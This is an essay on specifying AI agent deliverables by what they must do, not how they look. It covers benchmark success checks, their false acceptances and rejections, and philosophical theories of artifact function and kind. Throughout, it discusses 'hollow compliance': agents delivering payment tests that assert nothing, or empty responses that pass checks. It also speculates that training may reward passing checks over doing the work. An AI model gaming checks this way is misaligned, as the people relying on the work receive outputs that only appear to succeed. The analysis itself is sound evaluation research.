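# Specifying AI deliverables by function rather than form

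## Tasks, deliverables and success checks

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, running commands, editing files or using websites. The deliverable is the output that the task asks for and that someone is going to use. A formal description of a deliverable lists features that anyone can see without using it, such as a report of ten pages or a file of fifty tests. A functional description states what the deliverable must do, for whom and under what conditions, such as a report on which a board can base a decision or tests that catch faults. The two descriptions usually fit the same outputs, because things that work tend to share a familiar form. But an output can fit only one of them if it has the requested form and doesn't do the job, or does the job in a form that nobody expected.

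Researchers already include purpose when they define what agents produce. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 259 works, defines an artifact as "an intentionally produced, purpose-directed deliverable". One of its examples is a scientific poster, which has to preserve a paper's content, fit on a page and communicate the paper clearly. The survey notes that neither a plausible image nor a single quality score can establish that the poster is ready to deliver.

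### What a task definition contains

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, builds each task from an instruction in ordinary language, a self-contained computing environment, configuration settings, and a program that determines whether the agent succeeded. The instruction is the only specification the agent sees. Barber and Denain's FAQ on training environments, written for the research institute Epoch AI (2026), lists a prompt and a grader, set inside an environment. In both, a task definition essentially consists of an instruction, a working environment and a success check, meaning any procedure whose result determines whether the task counts as done.

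Test suites, scoring rubrics and human reviewers can all serve as success checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts these checks by whether code, a language model or a human judges the result. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it may reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. A language model can judge open-ended work, but its verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human judgments. Expert reviewers set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

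A task's instruction and its success check both describe the same deliverable, but they may not match. In an example from Anthropic, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. An agent can follow that instruction perfectly and still fail. Anthropic's guide therefore states that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks.

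Success checks are used in three settings, and a mistake has different consequences in each. In training, developers let a model attempt a task several times, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in these scores, notes that the usual training algorithm amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers. Training also accounts for much of the demand for such tasks. An employee of a company that builds them told Barber and Denain that requests for training use outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

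In a benchmark, the check measures the model without changing it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent reads a bug report and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

In ordinary delegation, someone asks for a piece of work, looks at what comes back, and accepts or returns it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for generating checks automatically, says that most tasks researchers collect from real-world use come with no automatic check. The success check is then whatever the recipient does, which may be a careful review or a glance at the length.

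### A difference of degree

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, as grading "observable behavior rather than a specific implementation", which is a functional check. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the opposite case, a SWE-bench Verified problem in which the bug report asked for a diagram tool to show Python type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the report never mentions. An agent that made the tool show type hints correctly but gave its function a different name failed before any test of the diagrams had run.

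Many requirements fall between form and function. "The program compiles" looks like a formal requirement, but checking it means running a compiler, so the result depends on how the code behaves as input to another program. Compiling is still not the program's purpose, and a program that compiles may compute nonsense. "The code is readable" also mixes the two. Short functions and consistent names are visible on the page, but readable code is code that another programmer can understand and change, which is an effect on a user. That effect may be a large part of what a project's maintainers asked for, since they will have to work with the code for years.

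A rough way to place a requirement between form and function is to ask how much of the deliverable's intended use is needed to check it. Counting a report's pages involves none of its intended use, and compiling code involves a little. Checking whether a report supports a good decision requires someone to try making a decision with it.

### The payments tests

Suppose a company asks an agent to write regression tests for its payments module, the code that charges cards and issues refunds. Regression tests are small programs that check whether a later change has broken something that used to work. The company could specify the tests by form, as 50 passing tests with 90% line coverage, meaning that at least 90% of the module's lines run during testing. It could instead specify them by function, as tests that fail when the module is broken. By implication, they must also pass when the module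 works, since a test that always fails is useless.

Here is one test that the agent might deliver:

```python
def test_refund():
    payment = charge(card="test-card", amount=100)
    refund(payment, amount=30)
```

And here is another:

```python
def test_refund_reduces_balance():
    payment = charge(card="test-card", amount=100)
    refund(payment, amount=30)
    assert payment.balance == 70
```

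Both tests run the same lines of the module, so they contribute equally to coverage, and both pass today. Suppose a programmer mistakenly changes a minus sign to a plus, so that a refund of 30 raises the balance to 130. The second test fails, but the first still passes because it asserts nothing about the result. It would still fail if the refund code crashed. Fifty tests like the first, spread across the module until 90% of its lines have run, would satisfy the formal description and let almost any arithmetic error through.

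Real test suites can be nearly this bad. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports suites with 100% coverage but a mutation score of 4%. The mutation score is the share of deliberately faulty versions of a program that the tests detect. Coverage is still useful, because a test cannot catch a mistake in a line that never runs. But larger suites tend to both cover and catch more, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage had no strong correlation with a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size. A rule that admits only tests that increase coverage can also reject good tests. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a large trial at Meta in which many of the tests that engineers accepted added no line coverage but substantially raised the mutation score.

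### Two errors

An output may pass or fail a success check whether or not it performs the requested function. When the formal description is the check for the payments tests, this gives four cases.

| | The tests catch faults | The tests do not catch faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Correct acceptance: 50 genuine tests, 90% coverage | Hollow compliance: 50 tests that assert nothing, 90% coverage |
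| **Check fails** | Wrongful rejection: 20 sharp tests of charges and refunds, 60% coverage | Correct rejection: 5 tests that assert nothing |

Hollow compliance occurs when an output passes the success check without performing the requested function, and wrongful rejection occurs when an output performs the function but fails the check. The word "passing" in the formal description causes another wrongful rejection that is easy to overlook. If the module already contains a bug, a good test may fail because it exposes the bug, and the suite then doesn't meet the requirement that all fifty tests pass.

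The research literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives. In Gupta and Joshi's notation, the false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that the check passes an output given that the output is wrong, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that the check fails an output given that it is right. They combine the two in

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdict carries no information. When the errors are random, J is also the factor by which they shrink the learning signal in training. Everything here presupposes an answer to what "right" means. Gupta and Joshi define it by the reward that the designer intends, and remark that this is already a choice: if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on a mistaken argument counts as a false positive.

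In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported on an audit by Datacurve of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. The audit estimated that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. If the first figure is a share of wrong submissions and the second a share of correct ones, J is about 0.68. For Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%, so J would be about 0.99. Datacurve therefore had an interest in the result. It also used a language model to decide which code was correct, so the audit depends on another success check that makes errors.

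The kind of error an audit finds depends heavily on which results the auditors examine. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details, as with `get_annotation`; in another 18.8%, they required functionality missing from the description. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also started from failures and judged 15.3% of them undeserved. Neither design can detect hollow compliance, which by definition occurs among the passes.

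In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes). Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the working changes did what was wanted depends on whether "fix this bug" includes "in a way that we can maintain".

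People are probably more likely to notice a success check that rejects correct work than one that accepts incorrect work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuilt old software, found 28 defects in its own success checks, of which 24 caused wrongful rejections and only 2 let incorrect work through. Researchers have a reason to investigate when a strong agent fails an easy task, but hollow compliance looks like success and rarely prompts an investigation. When one reader audited 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro problems for *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the most common fault was leniency. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

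Benchmark builders guard against the two errors with trial runs. *TerminalWorld* (2026) requires that a known correct solution pass all the tests and that an attempt which does nothing fail them all. Both precautions are sensible, but the second guarantees little. In the payments example, an empty file fails the formal requirement of 50 tests and 90% coverage, but 50 tests that check nothing meaningful can still pass.

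### Task validity and outcome validity

A correct verdict on the deliverable can still support a false conclusion about the agent. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore separate two conditions. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the check indicates that the task succeeded. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure. A benchmark score is evidence of capability only if both conditions hold. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

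Their best-known case comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses left the database unchanged and passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. The study of rebuilt software contains a similar case. One task called for a program to simulate fluid flow, which normally means dividing space into a grid and computing the flow across it. A 134-line program with no grid received full marks because it evaluated formulas printed in the specification. The researchers concluded that the task tested whether an agent could deliver a program that works against a specified interface, not whether it could solve the underlying equations.

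For the payments module, outcome validity fails when fifty hollow tests pass the check. Task validity would fail if the working environment contained an old, thorough test suite that the agent could copy. The company might not mind, since it would have its tests, but a laboratory measuring how well the agent writes tests would learn nothing. A person who delegates work therefore depends most on outcome validity. They need task validity mainly as an assurance that the task is possible, or when they treat one success as a reason to trust the agent with other work.

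Better checks need a target, and it is easy to fall back on form when choosing one. Even Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes code coverage among the objective measures it recommends for judging the quality of tests. The payments example raises three questions. The first is what makes an output count as the thing requested, which would settle whether fifty hollow tests are bad regression tests or not regression tests at all. The second is why outputs that do not do the job so often pass checks on form. The third is how far anyone can check the function itself, when regression tests exist to catch faults in code that nobody has written yet.

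## What it is for a made thing to have a function

Fifty tests that assert nothing will not catch an arithmetic error in the payments module. Catching such errors may still be their function, just as a jammed can-opener is still for opening cans. Missing the error counts as a failure only if the tests have that function.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing a function, and they developed many of their accounts for hearts and kidneys before applying them to tools. Four awkward cases bring out the differences:

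- a can-opener that has broken and will not open any can;
- a first prototype, which has no predecessors and may not work;
- a chair that someone pushes against a door to hold it open;
- the beaked masks that some European doctors wore in the seventeenth century, stuffed with herbs to purify the air, on the assumption that no such mask ever prevented plague.

Beth Preston, a philosopher of material culture, uses the term "phantom function" for cases like the masks, where neither the thing itself nor anything else of its kind has ever been able to perform the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the example of fertility talismans, and Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* adds a device that its inventor announced in 2013 as a time machine.

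### What a thing does and why it is there

Larry Wright proposes in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only the pumping is a function. Godfrey-Smith regards much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea in *Functions* (1993), although several of the writers reject that description.

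The word "because" is a problem when the thing is an artifact. A sundial has a gnomon, the upright part that casts the shadow, because someone believed it would cast a useful one. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that the designer's belief explains why such a part is present, and would do so even if the part did not work. A new prototype, for example, cannot exist because of something it has not yet done. The word "there" is also ambiguous. The chair is in the doorway because it holds the door, but it exists because people sit on chairs.

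Cummins gives functions a different job, which is to explain how a larger system manages to do something. By his definition, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if

1. x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
2. A explains the system's capacity to ψ adequately and appropriately, and x's capacity to φ is part of that explanation.

An assembly line can build a product because each station can do some simpler task, and a station's function is the task that helps explain how the line builds the product. Cummins adds that talking about functions is more useful when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole, and when much of the whole's capacity is explained by how the parts are organised. A chair against a door satisfies the definition but involves hardly any organisation.

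Nothing can malfunction in Cummins's sense of function. Millikan (2021) observes in *Biofunctions* that clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none has not gone wrong. A physical object also doesn't determine which system is being analysed. A washing machine, in Millikan's example, cleans clothes but may also warm the room and rattle the dishes in the cupboard. Someone has to choose which outputs to explain, which inputs to allow (about 110 volts and ordinary dirt, but no wet tar) and which background conditions to assume (a fairly level floor). Taking these limits from the machine's design would bring in a purpose, which Cummins's definition was meant to do without.

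### Direct and derived functions

Ruth Millikan's own notion, the proper function, is closer to purpose. She introduced it in a book in 1984 and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). "Proper" here means "own" and expresses no approval. Roughly, a thing A has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Direct function.** A is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of copies, which performed F partly because of the features that A copies, and A exists because they performed it.
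- **Derived function.** A is the product of something that had F as a proper function in the circumstances, and that normally gets F done by producing things like A.

An ordinary can-opener has a direct function because manufacturers copied earlier designs that opened cans. A jammed can-opener has the same direct function, since that function depends only on what the earlier designs did.

The standard example of a derived function is a chameleon's colour. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever worn before. That shade has no ancestors, but the mechanism in the skin that produced it does, and this mechanism has the function of matching the animal to its background and so hiding it. The new shade therefore has the function of hiding the chameleon. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions precisely.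 A product has F₂ as a derived function if and only if

1. its producer has both F₁ (making the product) and F₂ as proper functions,
2. the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁, and
3. the producer made this product in approximately the way that normally explains how it performs F₁.

A producer without a proper function has nothing to pass on, so its products derive none.

Human intentions can be producers too. On Millikan's view, an intention has the function of bringing about whatever the person intends, so a device that someone builds to open cans derives that function from the intention, even if it works on an entirely new principle and even if it doesn't work. She recalls Christopher Robin saying of his train brake, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet". She notes that the joke lies in his calling it very good, since nobody minds his calling it a brake.

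### Intentions and use plans

On intention-based accounts, an intention gives an artifact its function directly, whatever the history of that intention. In Karen Neander's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an artifact has a function as soon as its designer selects it for some effect, and the designer need only hope for that effect. Someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function in the same way. This makes functions very easy to acquire, and it makes it hard to say why hammering is not a function of shoes in the way that walking is, unless the intentions differ in some relevant way.

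Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas add a plan. A use plan is a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, by which someone pursues a goal. The plan for making coffee includes filling the pot with water and the filter with grounds. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, state when a person is justified in ascribing to a thing x the function of φ-ing, relative to a use plan p and an account A that supplies the grounds:

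- **Intention:** the person believes that x can φ, and that p achieves its goal partly because x can φ.
- **Causal role:** the person can justify these beliefs on the basis of A.
- **Evolution:** the person has communicated p and these beliefs to others, or has received p together with testimony that its designer held them.

Unlike the other accounts, the ICE theory, named for these initials, defines when someone may ascribe a function to an object. Two people with different evidence about the same object may therefore be entitled to ascribe different functions to it.

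Houkes and Vermaas then use plans to separate proper use from rational use. Use is proper when it follows a plan that a society has established, usually because acknowledged designers devised it, and rational when it follows a plan that makes practical sense. Holding a door with a chair is rational but not proper. Following an incompetent designer's instructions may be proper but fail to achieve the user's goal. They say malfunction occurs when proper use is not effective.

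### The verdicts compared

Preston accepts two kinds of function for artifacts. Proper functions are Millikan's direct functions, and system functions are Cummins's contributions to a larger system. Plates have the proper function of holding food, but they can also have system functions, such as serving as saucers under flowerpots or, in a stack, pressing water out of tofu. Preston leaves out derived functions because she doubts that intentions are independent of the process of copying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, people form the intention to make plates in cultures that already reproduce plates, so the purpose and the proper function arise together.

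The table shows whether each account gives the can-opener the function of opening cans, the prototype the function its inventor intended, the chair the function of holding the door, and the masks the function of preventing plague. Most entries follow from the accounts' definitions, not from anything their authors wrote about these cases.

| | Broken can-opener | First prototype | Chair against a door | Plague masks |
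|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Only on a loose reading of "does" | Doubtful, since a belief explains its presence | Yes, if "there" means in the doorway | No |
| Cummins | No | Only if it works | Yes, but trivially | No |
| Millikan | Yes, direct | Yes, derived, even if it fails | No, it only functions as a doorstop | Yes, derived from the makers' intentions |
| Houkes and Vermaas | Yes, for a user with good reason to think it works | Yes, if the designer can justify the plan and communicates it | Yes, relative to a shared doorstop plan, but not as proper use | Only if the medicine of the time justified the belief |
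| Preston | Yes, proper | Only if it works, as a system function | Yes, as a system function | No |

The masks are hardest for Preston to explain, because neither of her two kinds of function covers them. Artiga reports that she recognises the intuition that such things have functions but gives it up because she thinks no account can accommodate everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easier to deny functions to failed prototypes than to talismans, amulets and useless medicines, which people have reproduced in great numbers for a definite purpose.

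Millikan's direct functions don't cover the masks either, since no earlier mask prevented plague. If doctors kept ordering masks because the masks reassured patients, reassurance would be the direct function, whatever anyone intended. Artiga mentions a similar case, a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity although nobody in the group intends it to. Protection against plague could only be a derived function, and it would have to come from someone who wanted protection. If the craftsman only wanted to sell masks, the function might have to come from the doctor who ordered them.

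Artiga responds to such cases by combining history and intention. In a paradigm case of a thing with function F, people have reproduced things of that type partly because those things performed F, and an agent with some control over the thing also designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F. A mass-produced can-opener meets both conditions, but a prototype or a plague mask meets only the second, so it is not a paradigm case. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* also tries to cover evolved and intended functions together, by adding to the historical account a requirement that the effect contribute to a goal. Both proposals leave open how a thing that has never worked can have a function.

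### Why failure seems to need a history

Millikan argues that only a historical account can explain how a thing can have a function it cannot perform. If we defined can-openers by what they can do now, a jammed one would not count. Saying that typical can-openers open cans does not explain how the jammed one came to belong with them, and some things typically fail, as most mating displays may do. Similarity is not a good test either, because a piece of driftwood may closely resemble an oar without being one. A can-opener built on a new principle may also resemble no earlier can-opener and still be one, working or not.

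Another repair is to say that the thing would perform its function under normal conditions. Millikan asks what makes conditions normal, using the example of a mouse called Amos, who runs away from cats but wouldn't do so under water or at 1000 degrees Fahrenheit. If "normal" means "average for mice", then throwing all the other mice into outer space would change the normal conditions, and so change what Amos is disposed to do under them. If it means "best for the mouse", normal conditions contain no cats for Amos to run away from. If it means "conditions in which the mouse works properly", the definition is circular. She concludes that normal conditions must be something like the historical conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them to survive.

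The argument has a well-known, unwelcome consequence: if scattered molecules happened to form an exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate's heart would have no function, because it would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this and compares the heart to fool's gold. She also admits that the historical analysis persuades her because it works. Her objections to particular rivals may be sound, but they don't prove that every non-historical account must fail.

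Nanay (2013), in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function*, proposes an alternative to historical accounts of function. Nanay argues that those accounts are circular because the function of this heart depends on what earlier hearts did, but what made those things hearts was their function. Millikan's definition seems to avoid the circle by grouping things by copying, provided that one can trace a line of copies without mentioning what they are for. Nanay instead holds, roughly, that an organ has the function F if its doing F would help the organism, counting only possible situations fairly close to the actual one. A heart that has stopped keeps its function because it would help if it pumped. Nanay wants to extend this approach to artifacts. A jammed can-opener would help its owner if it opened cans, and that possibility may be close because only a bent wheel prevents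 it. How close a possibility has to be depends on the purposes of the person asking, which Nanay regards as an advantage.

Defenders of intention-based accounts can accept Millikan's examples and reject her conclusion, at least for artifacts. When a designer selects a device to open cans, the selection itself sets a standard, even if no ancestor of the device ever opened one. The device falls short of that standard if it never opens a can. Even Cummins concedes in a footnote that, relative to its designer's intentions, a device may have the function of preventing accidents although it cannot prevent any. He sets this use of "function" aside because he wants to explain brains and societies, which have no designers. Houkes and Vermaas go further and claim that use plans explain malfunction where other theories of function do not.

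Millikan answers that intentions can fail too, and that their purposes also come from history. She thinks people find this hard to accept because they assume they are fully conscious of whatever they intend. Both sides agree that a prototype that never works can have the function its inventor intended. They disagree about what makes an intention purposeful, but someone judging a deliverable can leave that question open.

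Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues more directly against intentions as the source of function, saying it would take something like magic to transfer a maker's goals to an inanimate object. This seems too quick, because a function can depend on people's attitudes without any such transfer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Searle's example of money, which has its functions because people collectively accept it as money, and nobody supposes that their acceptance enters the metal. Eaton's examples of accidents are stronger evidence. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and the popsicle from a drink left outside on a freezing night. In neither case did the function come from the maker's original goal. But someone then noticed what the product could do and chose to make more of it for that reason, so the cases count against the maker's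 first intention more than against intentions in general.

### Functions for a one-off output

An AI agent writes the payments tests once, for one module in one company. The file has no earlier version that people copied because it caught faults. Regression tests in general do have a lineage, and the file arguably belongs to it, since the agent's model presumably learned from many earlier tests. But the hollow `test_refund` copies only part of what made those tests useful. It has the name and the function calls, which are enough to reveal a crash, but lacks the comparison with an expected balance, which would reveal wrong arithmetic. It could be a sound copy of a test for crashes or a defective copy of a complete test. On Millikan's account, malformed copies keep their functions, as a mispronounced word does, so we can't tell from the lineage alone which it is.

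On Cummins's account, the test that compares the balance with 70 has a function because it contributes to the company's capacity to keep refund errors out of its software. It has this function even if nobody ever breaks the refund code, because a capacity can exist without being exercised. The hollow test lacks this function, but it contributes to the team's capacity to report 90% coverage, which is equally a function by Cummins's definition. His account can therefore describe what the tests do, but it gives the company no standard for calling them defective.

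Derived functions supply a standard. If the company's intention in making the request counts as the producer, its function is to get a test file written (F₁) and, through that file, to get faults caught (F₂). By Roloff's conditions the file then has the derived function of catching faults, and fifty hollow tests are in the same position as the jammed can-opener. The weak point is the requirement that production follow roughly the normal course. An agent seems to meet it by reading the module, working out what could go wrong and writing tests accordingly, but not by adding function calls until coverage reaches 90%. The definition does not specify how large a departure from the normal course is too large.

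The agent itself could also be the producer, and the result may then be quite different. It would need a proper function of its own, but not intentions, since the pigment mechanism in a chameleon's skin has none. If an agent writes tests in a certain way because its training rewarded tests that passed a success check, then passing the check may be what this behaviour is for, and hollow tests that pass would be fulfilling their function. Training adjusts a model and does not obviously copy anything, so Millikan's conditions for a direct function may not apply to it. But Justin Garson and David Papineau, whose theory Roloff discusses, hold that selective retention can create functions without reproduction. The developers presumably also wanted the agent to do useful work, which would give it a second, conflicting function. Deriving the tests' function therefore gives a definite answer only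 once it is clear whose purpose counts.

On Houkes and Vermaas's account, the tests' function depends on how the company plans to use the file. Suppose that its engineers will run the tests after every change and hold back the release if one fails. An engineer may then ascribe the function of exposing faults to the tests if she has good reason to believe that they would fail on faulty code. The agent's assurance that they would is testimony, only as good as the agent's grounds for it. The coverage figure gives her little further reason to believe it. If she reads `test_refund` and sees that it never checks the balance, she can no longer believe that it would expose a wrong balance, so she is no longer justified in ascribing that function to it.

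The use-plan account and the derived account therefore support different complaints about the same file. On the derived account, the function comes from the request, so the company can object that the tests do not do what they are for. On the use-plan account, it can object that the agent offered the tests for a purpose without good reason to think they would serve it. This complaint could be fair even if the tests turned out to work by luck.

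The hollow tests may work well under a different plan, where the company only wants to show an auditor a file of fifty passing tests with 90% coverage. The original request mentioned only those two numbers, so it fits either plan. The company could rule out the audit plan by adding one sentence saying that engineers will run the tests after every change and stop the release when one fails.

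## What makes something a member of an artifact kind

An artifact kind is a category of made things, such as chairs, test suites or audit reports. Most people who request work name an artifact kind and rely on the name to convey most of what they want. If the fifty hollow payments tests belong to the kind "regression test", the company got the kind of thing it asked for, but poor examples of it. If they don't, its complaint is more like that of a customer who ordered a chair and received a heap of dirt.

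### Kinds defined by function

The obvious answer is that things belong to a kind because of what they are for. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, splits this view into two conditions before arguing against both:

- The artifact condition: necessarily, every artifact has some function.
- The kind condition: necessarily, for every artifact kind K, there is some function that all and only the members of K have.

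If every artifact belongs to some kind, anyone who accepts the kind condition must also accept the artifact condition. Both conditions concern the function the maker intended. Driving a car over oranges can crush them for juice, but nobody builds cars for that, so a car is not a juicer.

Hilary Kornblith wrote in 1980 that, for the most part, two artifacts seem to belong to the same kind because they perform the same function. Bottle openers look very different from one another, but they all open bottles. Lynne Rudder Baker adds that the name of a kind often just names its function, as with "polisher", "scraper" and "life preserver". She holds that each such kind has a proper function, which its members have necessarily. People also seem to learn what unfamiliar objects are by learning their functions. Someone who comes across a rheostat, for example, finds out what it is by hearing that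 it controls an electric current.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, points out that if we take Kornblith's word "perform" literally, broken screwdrivers are not screwdrivers, and woks belong to the same kind as metal snow sleds of the same shape. Baker avoids these problems by tying the function to the maker's intentions, so that an artifact keeps its function even when it can't carry it out. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, she says that telephones are always subject to malfunction because of the kind of object they are. The more plausible version of function essentialism therefore allows a kind to have members that can't perform their function.

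Juvshik's counterexamples to the artifact condition include doodles drawn in a boring meeting, a child's Lego spaceship and a case from Risto Hilpinen in which someone cuts a triangle out of cardboard for no further purpose. People make all of these intentionally, but the objects don't seem to be for anything.

Randall Dipert replies, in an argument developed for works of art, that people are rational and wouldn't make art for no reason, so whatever need it meets can count as its function. By the same reasoning, a doodle would be for relieving boredom. Juvshik answers that this confuses the maker's reason with the object's function. Suppose Juvshik has a fight with his boyfriend and builds a chair in the garage to calm down. The chair is for sitting on, and it would be odd to hand it to Juvshik the next time he was upset, because building it was what calmed him. On the same view, an agent's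 training might explain why it wrote the payments tests without settling what they are for.

Another reply is that every artifact at least has the function of satisfying its maker's intention. Juvshik objects that this function explains nothing beyond what the intended features already explain. The cardboard triangle satisfies its maker because it is triangular and made of cardboard.

Baker sets such cases aside by limiting her theory to "technical artifacts", which people make for practical purposes. Juvshik objects that this comes close to saying that artifacts with functions have functions. The restriction seems harmless for deliverables, because someone is going to use them. But we can't determine which kind a deliverable belongs to just from knowing that it has a function.

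The kind condition is supposed to distinguish artifact kinds by function, but it fails on ordinary examples. Chairs and stools both seat one person. Back support doesn't separate them, because some chairs have no backs and some barstools do. Bicycles, tricycles and unicycles also share a function, as do clocks and watches. Regression tests, type checkers (which look for mismatched kinds of data in a program) and software that monitors live payments all catch faults.

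Some philosophers save the condition by making kinds much narrower. Crawford Elder counts the Eames 1957 desk chair as a genuine kind, with its own structure and history, but not corkscrews. Juvshik objects that this gives up what made the view attractive, which was that it seemed to explain everyday kinds. Such narrow kinds would also be little use to a requester, who asks for regression tests, not for tests of one particular historical design.

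A weaker condition requires only that all members of a kind share a function, which other kinds may also share. Juvshik argues against this condition with an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which someone builds a boat purely for show and intends it never to touch water. It still seems to be a boat. Simon Evnine replies that the show boat has two conflicting functions. Because its maker intended to make a boat, it has the function associated with that kind, carrying people or goods over water. It also has an idiosyncratic function, being for show, which comes from the maker's particular plans.

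Juvshik denies that the show boat is for transport, partly because its maker could fairly tell anyone who sailed it, "That's not what my boat is for!" This seems weak evidence, because a collector who keeps a bottle of wine as an investment might say much the same to a guest who wanted to drink it, and the wine would still be for drinking. Works of art are a harder case for Evnine, because they have no function in common and some may have none at all. Evnine concedes this and doubts that every artifact has a function.

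### Kinds defined by the maker's intention

Bloom's own account starts from the show boat, whose maker intended it to be a boat but didn't intend anyone to sail it. Bloom proposes that a chair is anything successfully made with the intention that it be the same kind of thing as existing and earlier chairs. Hilpinen similarly holds that an agent produces an artifact by intending to make something that fits a description, such as "triangular figure", and succeeding to some degree. The cardboard triangle is therefore an artifact even though it has no function.

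Bloom offers his proposal as psychology, a claim about how people classify things. Thomasson turns it into a claim about what the things are, and finds that it needs revision. The maker of the first knife could not have intended it to be like earlier knives, because there weren't any. Intending to make "one of these" is also not enough. In Bloom's example, someone who knows the rules of chess can turn a penny into a pawn by deciding to use it as one, but someone who has only seen pawns cannot, because she doesn't know what a pawn is.

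Thomasson therefore requires the maker to have some definite idea of the kind. On her account, x is a K only if

1. x is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K,
2. the maker has a substantive concept of what Ks are, which largely matches that of some group of earlier makers, if there were any, and
3. the maker intends to realise that concept by giving x the features that matter for being a K.

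These features may be functional, structural, aesthetic or historical, and different kinds weight them differently. Juvshik, who favours an account of this type, gives the example of an A-frame cottage, which is a home but is an A-frame mainly because of its steep roof. Thomasson treats a stricter version of these conditions as both necessary and sufficient for strict kinds such as Peking duck, whose makers all work to one exact concept. For looser kinds such as bottles or keys, which have changed a lot over time, she claims only that the conditions are necessary.

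Intending to make a chair is not enough to make one. Bloom imagines a madman who makes a tiny pile of dirt, assumes that people will happily sit on it and announces that he has made a chair. He is sincere, and the pile has turned out as he wanted. Bloom thinks the man probably never intended to make a chair in our sense, because his idea of a chair is so far from ours. Thomasson's second condition rules the pile out for the same reason. If the man instead has the ordinary concept of a chair and is merely deluded about the pile, the pile fails her first condition, because it has almost none of the features of a chair.

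Thomasson illustrates what "largely successful" means with a potter who tries to make a cup. If the wet clay flies off the wheel, there is no cup. But if the potter makes a roughly flared cylinder with a base and a gap that lets liquid out, the result may be a deformed cup. It cannot do what cups are for, but it has enough of the other features to count as one. Thomasson accepts that "largely" is vague and thinks it should be, because our words for artifacts are vague in the same way.

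Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, objects that accounts like Thomasson's give makers too much authority, since later users may treat a device as something its inventor never meant it to be. Paths and villages are also a problem because they can arise without anyone intending to make them, though Thomasson excludes such cases from her account. Güngür, in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, responds to such difficulties by arguing that there are several correct ways to sort artifacts into kinds, each suited to different practices.

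On Thomasson's account, the hollow `test_refund` is probably like the leaking cup, since it works well enough to reveal a crash but not a wrong balance. This assumes the agent was trying to write a regression test and had roughly the same idea of one as programmers. If it only had the idea of a function that runs many lines of code and has a name starting with "test", it was closer to the madman.

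### How people classify artifacts

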